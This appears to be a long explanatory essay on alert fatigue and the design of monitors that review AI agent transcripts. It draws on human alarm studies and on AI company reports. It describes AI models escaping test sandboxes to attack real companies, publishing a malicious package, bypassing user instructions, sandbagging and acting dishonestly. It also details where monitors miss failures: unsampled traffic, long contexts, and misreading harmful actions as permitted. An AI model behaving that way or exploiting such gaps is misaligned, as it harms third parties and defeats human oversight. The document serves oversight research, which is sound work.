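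A larger study by the same group covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable, according to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP). They seem to have known which alarms were urgent, partly from the type of alarm. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to the rest in 10.4 minutes. So a long average delay doesn't show that people are missing the alarms that matter, although 50 actionable alarms are too few to estimate how often they do.

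Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than the number in the past two hours, in which case a few hours with fewer alarms wouldn't make responses much faster.

### Drug warnings and reminders

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The 112 clinicians it studied, at health centres in and around New York, accepted fewer than 1% of 326,203 drug warnings.

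The 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, are more informative, because there were so few acceptances to explain among the other alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of these reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance did not vary measurably with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

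The 30% drop in acceptance rate hardly changes how many reminders a clinician accepts per visit. At the typical 3.2 reminders per visit, a clinician who accepts 19% of them acts on about 0.6. With one more reminder and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the number is still just under 0.6. Clinicians seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention for reminders, which they spread over however many they got. This pattern comes from comparing different clinicians, so it may not hold for one person whose load increases. If transcript reviewers behave the same way, sending them more alerts would help them find hardly any more failures.

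Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders from their launch to see whether dismissing them became a habit. Acceptance didn't decline over time. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the evidence on habit is mixed. They recommend removing repeated alerts, which could also help with AI monitors, since these are likely to repeat the same false alarms.

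### Security analysts

The existing job most like reviewing AI transcripts is probably analyst in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent also reported 1 real threat in every 100 alerts, but another said 50 in 200 were legitimate.

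Several interviewees separated alarms raised in error from what one called "benign triggers", where the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity is legitimate. One analyst had a customer that apparently sold a folding "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, benign triggers account for most of the alarms that analysts call false.

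The analyst needs to know what the customer sells, because a more accurate pattern-matcher would still flag the furniture. Likewise, a reviewer can't judge an agent's deletion without knowing what the user allowed.

Ignoring an alert can allow a serious breach. Before attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the company's new detection software had flagged their malicious program. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the software, which is plausible but only a guess about a single case.

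In a newer study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. They may have recognised familiar alarms without working out what had happened. That is efficient as long as real attacks look different from the usual false alarms, but it would be a poor way to catch an attack that resembles them. The study was small and the participants knew they were being watched, so we can't infer from it how well analysts do at the end of a long shift.

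### Where false alerts did little harm

Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft seem to be getting too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 of these alerts to see if false ones had a "cry wolf" effect. Overall, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered where false alerts were more common, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by the same researchers, gives the number of centres as five. With so few centres to compare, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

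The main explanation seems to be that controllers didn't depend on the alert. They watched the aircraft themselves and often changed a flight path before the alert came, though they relied on alerts more when a conflict was hard to visualise. A transcript reviewer nearly always has to rely on the alert, because nobody was watching the session and the reviewer would never have opened the transcript without it.

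The controllers' alerts were also far more reliable than most of the others described here. More than half were real, compared with 0.9% of the alerts from the monitor in the worked example at the start. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) concluded from an experiment on cockpit alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. However, they tested a ratio of four false alarms to each miss, while the monitor in the worked example produces about 1,000 false alarms for each miss.

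Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a system in West African airspace where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false, mostly because the software saw one aircraft as two. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they still analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while the other 7 simply suppressed them. No incident resulted, but only two alerts were genuine, so there was little opportunity for one. The alerts also came about once a day, which gave controllers more time to check each one than they would have with an alarm every eight minutes.

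### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In its first account of auto mode, the automated check that replaces these requests, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026, Anthropic reported 97%. These requests are a weak kind of alert, because the software makes them for whole categories of action whether or not anything looks wrong.

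If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, although people may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

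The decline is consistent with alert fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before the session could have tired them. Some may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work, and others may not have understood the command. They were also in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting a real project might do better.

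Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point disabled permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks disabled. The seven controllers made the same choice, which removes the true alerts along with the false ones.

Auto mode asks the user much less often. A block doesn't end the session, and the user hears about it only if Claude asks for approval or the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The false positive rate of 0.4% means an average of one wrongly blocked action in every 250 checked, so it would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 blocks by false alarms alone. If each false alarm instead stopped the agent until a person answered, an agent making two checked actions a minute would stop about every two hours. That would be tolerable for someone at their desk, but it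 would ruin an overnight run. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had a block of any kind.

The check works in two stages. A quick first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which is much the same job as a human reviewer's. Anthropic's error rates imply that the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct flags, which raises the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

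### Correct flags that people dismissed

Human reviewers at Anthropic have also mistaken real problems for false alarms. Anthropic trains its models partly in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some have flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Automated monitors look for these environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is justified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that reviewers in some cases dismissed flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

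By spring 2026 Anthropic was making environments faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix the problems. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, or how many they dismissed. The backlog suggests they may have been overloaded, but they may also have had plenty of time and misjudged a subtle flaw.

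Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make its monitors more precise. Both measures are needed because stricter criteria make each dismissal slower. If most flags were false, the queue would grow and reviewers would be under more pressure to hurry. More precise monitors would shorten the queue and give reviewers more reason to take each flag seriously.

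### How unread alerts lower recall

What matters in the end is the share of failures that a person recognises, which is

system recall = monitor recall × share of alerts read carefully × share of failures recognised in those alerts

In the worked example, the monitor flags 90 of 100 failures and raises 10,089 alerts. Suppose reviewers recognise every failure in the alerts they read carefully and are as likely to skip a real alert as a false one.

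| Alerts read carefully | Failures found | System recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 45 | 45% |
| 20% | 18 | 18% |

The monitor is the same in every row, so a test of the monitor alone would give 90% each time. If reviewers also missed 30% of the failures in the alerts they read, as people did with rare targets in the luggage experiment, the number of failures found in the middle row would fall to about 32.

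The loss is smaller if reviewers can tell which alerts to skip, as the nurses seem to have done, and may be larger if real failures resemble the false alarms reviewers see every day.

Careless reading also distorts the company's figures. If reviewers read half the alerts and close the rest as false, the monitor's precision appears to be 0.45% instead of 0.9%. Reviewers would then have even less reason to trust the next alert, partly because they had dismissed real failures as false alarms.

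A more sensitive monitor can lead reviewers to find fewer failures. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 alerts carefully, about half of the 10,089, and find 45 failures. The developer then lowers the threshold to raise the monitor's recall from 90% to 95%. Under the normal distributions used earlier, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2.5%, and the number of alerts would rise to about 24,900. Reviewers could read only a fifth of them and would find 19 failures.

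## What have AI companies found when monitoring at scale?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and found four incidents. This gives a rough base rate for one kind of serious failure, thousands of times lower than the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

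All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found the first three incidents after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its tests two days later, and within a day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

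In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded user data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from, and 15 outside computers installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it identified the system as real. The Opus 4.7 attack happened in four runs, so the three incidents involved six runs in total.

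The 141,006 runs did not include a set of runs in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed this set. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to abort the task, and then broke into a third party's machine.

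The first scan therefore found six of the seven runs now known, a recall of 86%. That figure doesn't measure how well the scan judged transcripts, because the scan never read the seventh. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm there were no other incidents. Those were the right questions, because a count of failures means little unless we know which runs were searched.

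After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from many tests unrelated to hacking, from reinforcement learning environments, and from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The search was a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a more accurate later stage. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

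Seven runs in 481 million is a base rate of about 1 in 69 million. The first stage only had to reduce the number of transcripts the second stage read, and it did so by a factor of 52 while keeping the known incidents. About 1 in 1.3 million of the transcripts it escalated belonged to an incident. A monitor with that precision would be useless for alerting people. Reviewers spending six minutes on a short excerpt from each escalated transcript would have needed 920,000 hours, or about 460 years of full-time work.

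The second stage had to be much more selective. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would have sent about 92,000 harmless transcripts to human reviewers. For half of its flags to be real, it could have wrongly flagged only seven of the 9.2 million. Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't give the number of transcripts flagged, so we can't calculate the search's overall precision.

The base rate in the first scan was 1 in 23,500, almost 3,000 times higher than in the wider search, although the two counts include nearly the same failures. The rates differ because the first scan covered hacking tests with possible internet access, while the wider search added hundreds of millions of sessions in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01% would have a precision of about 28% in the first scan. In the wider search, about 1 in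 7,600 of its alerts would be real.

Neither figure measures how often Claude breaks into computers in general. The same outside partner built all the tests in which the incidents happened, so the rate in that partner's tests was probably higher than 1 in 23,500. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything. The wider search found the four known incidents again, but this shows only that it could detect cases like those, so it is weak evidence about incidents of a different kind.

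### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the activity either.

Anthropic found three of the incidents within a day of starting to look, so they can't have been especially hard to recognise. The company had not been reading most of these transcripts. It says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It was able to search the transcripts later because it had kept the records.

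In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a police website in July, and that the company had taken about two months to find out. Submitting a tip takes one short action, so this case is closer to a local failure than a day-long break-in is.

Recall, as usually measured, ignores such delays. A failure that a company finds after seven months counts as caught, just like one it finds within a minute. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but the 15 computers had already installed it by then. A monitor that read every transcript overnight could have had perfect recall without preventing any of those installations.

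### Replaying the runs through monitors

Each of the seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic used transcripts from the first three incidents to test whether its monitors would have flagged the agents' actions. The monitors included auto mode, the check on Claude Code's commands described earlier, and an *offline monitor*, which reads transcripts after the agent has acted. Anthropic uses the offline monitor on its employees' agents.

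| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | about 1% |
| Internal research model breaks into a company | 7% | flagged the incident, no share given |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | 55% | about 50% during the attack |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the incident in the Mythos 5 transcript, which has 1,881 actions. But if the monitor's errors on different actions were independent, then at a rate of 1% per action it would have flagged about 19 of them, and the chance of flagging none would have been practically zero.

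The reason is that such a monitor also flags harmless work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, reports that an earlier version of the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, a harmless session with 1,881 actions would also get about 19 flags, so the count would not have set the Mythos 5 run apart. The flags did stand out in the Opus 4.7 run, where the attack on the real company took up about the last 260 of 2,074 actions. The monitor flagged about half of those 260, when a 1% rate would produce two or three flags.

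The low figures seem to come from a monitor repeating one mistake. In the Mythos 5 run, the offline monitor treated action after action as permitted. Auto mode seems to have made a similar mistake with the internal model, whose run looked unusually like a regular exercise. Auto mode is instructed not to block hacking that the exercise calls for. Once a monitor has misjudged the situation, later actions may be hardly more likely to raise an alert than the first.

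For this reason, the thousands of actions in the replay are not independent tests. Auto mode's average block rate across the three incidents is 43%. If it had blocked each action independently with that probability, a run of more than 1,200 actions could not have had only 7% blocked. Estimating how often a monitor misses whole incidents requires many different incidents, and three are too few.

Even if auto mode had blocked only 7% of the agent's actions, someone might have been alerted, because auto mode prompts the user after 20 blocks in a session. If the blocks had been spread evenly, the twentieth would have come after about 290 actions. But the agent could have done serious harm by then, and Anthropic doesn't think auto mode would have reliably prevented it.

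A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a block, because the recorded actions stay the same. Anthropic therefore ran a limited number of tests in which the models continued from a blocked action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the internal model rarely tried to go on. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. For the first two models, one correct block might have been more effective than the percentages suggest.

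Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. These flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript and would have ended each session within its first 7,000 tokens. The instructions described a hacking exercise, which probably triggered the flags, and many of the flagged turns came before the models reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they flag too much. If the classifiers stopped every such test, they would catch every incident, but only 1 in 23,500 of their alerts in the first scan would have been real.

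Auto mode's 55% for Opus 4.7 needs similar caution, because the model spent nearly 90% of its run attacking its intended target. If the percentage covers the whole run, many of the blocked actions may have been legitimate parts of the exercise. After the incidents, Anthropic built new monitors to stop agents from leaving their test environments. These caught the behaviour reliably, but that is to be expected because the incidents prompted their design.

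### How much of the traffic monitors read

A monitor can't flag a failure in text it never reads, so the share of traffic a company samples limits recall. In its April report, Anthropic gives sampling rates for its internal use of Claude. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report, lists the same rates, with a newer model doing part of the monitoring.

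Anthropic runs two offline monitors. The first reads only an agent's latest output, including its reasoning. It reads all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 5% of other outputs that have extended reasoning and show signs of tool use. The second monitor also reads the transcript up to that point. It samples 25% of consequential actions from the common agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads anything the first monitor flags.

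Suppose the monitor in the worked example read only 2,000 of the million transcripts, or 0.2%, chosen at random. It would raise about 20 alerts and catch, on average, 0.18 of the 100 failures, so the company would most likely find none. The monitor's recall on the transcripts it read would still be 90%, and its expected precision would still be 0.9%. Neither a laboratory test nor the quality of the alerts would therefore show that the company was missing 99.8% of its failures.

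Sampling works better for estimating how common a failure is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from Anthropic's offline monitoring. Agents got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs and were clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are per output and include only cases the monitors caught.

Anthropic samples individual exchanges rather than whole sessions, so it is more likely to catch repeated failures than isolated ones. In a run as long as Mythos 5's, which had 1,881 actions, a 0.2% sampling rate would select about four actions on average. The chance of at least one flag would be about 85% if the monitor flagged half of the actions it read, but under 4% if it flagged 1% of them. A failure confined to one action would have only a 0.2% chance of being sampled.

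A monitor that reads the preceding transcript has more chances to catch that action, because every later sample includes it. With a sampling rate of 25% and ten more eligible actions after the failure, there is a 96% chance that at least one sample includes the failure. According to rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach this monitor at some point. But when the monitor reads a failure only as part of the history, the failure is further back in a longer text, and monitors tend to miss more there.

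Anthropic tested how transcript length affects its own monitor. On a difficult set of 20 transcripts from *MonitorBench*, recall was 87%. It fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text in front, and to 32% with another 200,000 tokens after the failure. Anthropic notes that the last condition is less like real use, because the monitor normally runs many times during one transcript. On Anthropic's own set of cases, which included reckless actions from real sessions, recall was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens in front. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on the failure, even for a single monitor.

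Some traffic may also go unmonitored. rud.is describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. People noticed the failure without a monitor because the jobs were gone, but they might have missed a less visible one, such as an altered file.

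A much larger gap affected the contractors who rate Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for all their traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned them off also stopped them from recording flags, so Anthropic got no alerts for eleven months, whether or not there was misuse. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the stored transcripts. Outside deliberate tests, the classifier raised 62 flags, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now considers other undiscovered gaps more likely.

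### Fifty transcripts a week

People at Anthropic see only a tiny part of what the monitors read. Researchers review about 50 transcripts a week, according to both the April report and the blog's account of the August report. Reading that many long transcripts in full would take dozens of people, so Anthropic uses software to summarise transcripts and pick out the most concerning actions.

In the April report, the monitor that reads the preceding transcript flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, and a second stage removed 95% of those flags. Anthropic doesn't give the volume of traffic in that report, but if the monitor read a million exchanges a week, it would raise 10,000 flags, and 500 would remain after the second stage. The summarising software would then select about 30 of those for a researcher to look at.

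Because reviewers read a fixed number of transcripts, the standard for human review rises as traffic grows. If agents did twice as much work and caused twice as many failures, reviewers would still see 50 transcripts a week, so some failures that would previously have made the list would be left out, even if nobody changed the monitor's threshold.

Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to one day's traffic. Four of the five reached the reviewers, which suggests a recall of 80%, but with only five cases the true recall could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

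On two occasions, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a person through this process. Anthropic says this is because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, such as sabotage of safety research. That is a reasonable use of 50 places a week, but it means the company can miss a destructive local action that a monitor correctly flagged.

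The process also found several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's internal use, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. We can't calculate recall from these cases, because no one knows how many similar failures went undetected. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead assess their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain a harmful action.

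### OpenAI's alerts and its monitor for whole sessions

OpenAI's monitor also raised few enough alerts for people to read. In March 2026, the company reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Across tens of millions of transcripts, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or one for every 10,000 to 100,000 transcripts.

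OpenAI's figure is a count of alerts per transcript, not a base rate of misbehaviour. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the rate of alerts about real work was lower. The rate of actual failures could be lower still if some alerts were false, or higher if the monitor missed many. Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 1% of exchanges, but comparing this with OpenAI's figure would be misleading because it is a first-stage rate per exchange.

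Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained why the company had begun to monitor whole sessions as well as single actions. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused access after the model did things that earlier tests hadn't covered.

In one case OpenAI describes, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task's public instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model followed the public instructions, getting around restrictions on outside access to submit the results. Submitting code to GitHub is ordinary for a coding agent, so a monitor has to connect the submission with the user's earlier instruction to recognise it as a failure. OpenAI also describes sequences of actions in which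 each step could pass as acceptable but nobody would have approved the result.

The new monitor reads the session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user is the person most likely to know what the agent was allowed to do, but every false alarm interrupts their work. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands also showed that people readily approve dangerous actions when they want to get on with a task.

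OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't report recall or a false positive rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so part of any improvement could be due to chance.

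One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the agent had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm. A low severity rating accurately describes the damage, but the monitor would have had to catch the same text if the command had worked. For measuring recall, it makes more sense to grade a miss by what the action could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious, and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less often without weakening it. This requires making the monitor better at distinguishing unwanted actions from harmless ones, because just raising the threshold would weaken it.

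## Which monitoring designs catch more without flooding reviewers?

Raising a monitor's threshold produces fewer false alerts but more missed failures. A better design can reduce both, though it may need more computing or more of the reviewers' time.

### Splitting a transcript into segments

Monitors tend to miss failures in long texts, so having them read less at a time might help. Researchers tested this on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from METR's MALT collection. In 260 of them, the agent was *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than it could) or doing something METR grouped with it. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, gave scores from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. It either read the whole transcript at once or scored it in segments of 20 messages, and the highest segment score became the transcript's score.

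| Behaviour | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that the segment monitor caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | 86% |
| Refusing the task | 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | small gain |
| Reasoning about unexpected aspects of the task | none (both missed all 53) |
| Giving up early | none (both missed all 17) |

Reading the whole transcript worked better in only one case. The researchers suspect that splitting helped where the evidence was in one stretch of the transcript, but they didn't measure this. An agent that gives up early may do nothing suspicious in any segment, and a monitor can only recognise the failure if it knows what the agent could still have tried. Both methods gave scores near 0 in the last two categories, so a somewhat lower threshold wouldn't have helped.

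The largest gain was also for the mildest behaviour, solving only part of the problem. The agents had instructions to do this to help the user learn, and the researchers removed those instructions before the monitor read the transcript.

The segment monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts. This is encouraging because false alarms add up across segments, but a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% per transcript could also have produced this result. Splitting adds little computing because the monitor reads each token only once, whereas the repeated checks described earlier reread the whole session each time.

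### Overlap and lost context

A boundary between segments can cut a failure in two. With 1,500-token segments, this happens to about 2% of 30-token commands. But if the monitor needs a 600-token passage, including the command and its surrounding text, to recognise the failure, a boundary cuts about 40% of such passages.

If 1,500-token segments overlap so that each starts 750 tokens after the previous one, every passage of up to 750 tokens appears whole in at least one segment. The monitor then has to read twice as much text and has twice as many chances to raise a false alarm, though neighbouring segments will often raise the same false alarm because they share half their text.

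Overlap can't help when the relevant instruction is 200,000 tokens earlier. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that copies a user's pictures into a folder called "upload". This could be a backup, and a monitor given only the commands classified it as harmless. A monitor also given the task and the agent's reasoning flagged it, because the agent was preparing to send the pictures out without permission.

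A developer can attach the user's instructions to every segment. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long, doing this for 200 segments of 1,500 tokens increases the reading by two thirds. The extra context can justify the extra reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers found serious gaps about half as often when one filter judged each reply together with its question (2 in 226,000 attempts) as when separate filters judged questions and replies (13 in 695,000). The difference is uncertain because testers found so few gaps. The combined filter cost 50% more to run.

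More context can also make a monitor worse. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, filtering the monitor's input improved detection in seven of eight comparisons. Agents often explained their unauthorised actions openly, and monitors given the full explanation tended to treat those actions as requested by the user.

### Averages and maximums

A monitor that scores segments must combine its scores into one verdict, and averaging them nearly erases a local failure. Suppose, as before, that harmless segments have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a transcript of 100 segments contains one failure, with a mean score of 4. The failure raises the transcript's average by 4/100, or 0.04. The averages of harmless transcripts have a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, so the failure moves the average by only 0.4 standard deviations.

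For n segments, the shift is 4/√n. The table compares the average with the maximum when each flags 1% of harmless transcripts.

| Segments | Shift of the average, in its own standard deviations | Recall, average | Recall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.4% | 40% |

At 1,000 segments, averaging segment scores does little better than flagging 1% of transcripts at random. Taking the maximum keeps the failure's full score but also picks up the largest noise, so its recall also falls as transcripts get longer.

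A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. Suppose a failure raises the scores of ten neighbouring tokens by 1.5 standard deviations each. If the noise on different tokens is independent, the average over those ten tokens rises by 4.7 of its own standard deviations. A single outlying token 5 standard deviations above normal would raise that average by only 1.6 of them. The window should be about as long as the failure, because a much longer one dilutes the signal.

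The choice between using the maximum score and the average score matters less when the text is short or has errors throughout. In a test of detectors for made-up content, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.783 for the maximum and 0.759 for the average with one language model, and 0.739 for both with another.

### Google's probes for long inputs

Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built monitors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes *activation probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running another language model on the text. DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

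The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long ones made by adding software code to shorter requests. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
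| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe was adequate on short inputs but missed nearly every attack in long ones. The probe in the third row adds up the highest token scores on 20 learned measures. It caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The compounding formula gives that rate if a long input has about 150 times as many independent chances of a false alarm as a short one.

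Some of this contrast comes from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set using only short inputs. A probe that catches every long attack but flags most harmless long inputs probably has too low a threshold for long inputs, and a higher one would have removed some of the false alarms.

The researchers chose a probe that scores each input by its highest ten-token average. It handled long inputs well even though it wasn't trained on any. Training on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The probe was weaker on conversations that became harmful over several turns, missing 26% of those attacks. It is also unsuitable for alerting people directly, because if 1 in 10,000 long inputs were an attack, fewer than 1% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks.

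### Adding a second monitor

In a cascade, such as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a monitor that uses little compute chooses which transcripts a more accurate monitor reads. Suppose 10 of a company's 10 million transcripts contain a failure. If the first monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, it passes on an average of 9.5 failures and about 200,000 harmless transcripts. If the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% on those transcripts, it flags an average of about 8.6 failures and 200 harmless transcripts.

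| Design | Failures caught | False alerts | Precision | Transcripts the accurate monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 9.5 | 200,000 | 0.005% | none |
| Accurate monitor alone | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 10 million |
| Cascade | 8.6 | 200 | 4.1% | 200,000 |

The cascade raises a fiftieth as many false alerts as the accurate monitor alone, but misses 0.45 more failures on average. At six minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 21 hours instead of 1,000. If the accurate monitor costs 100 times as much per transcript as the cheap one, the cascade costs 3% as much as running the accurate monitor on every transcript.

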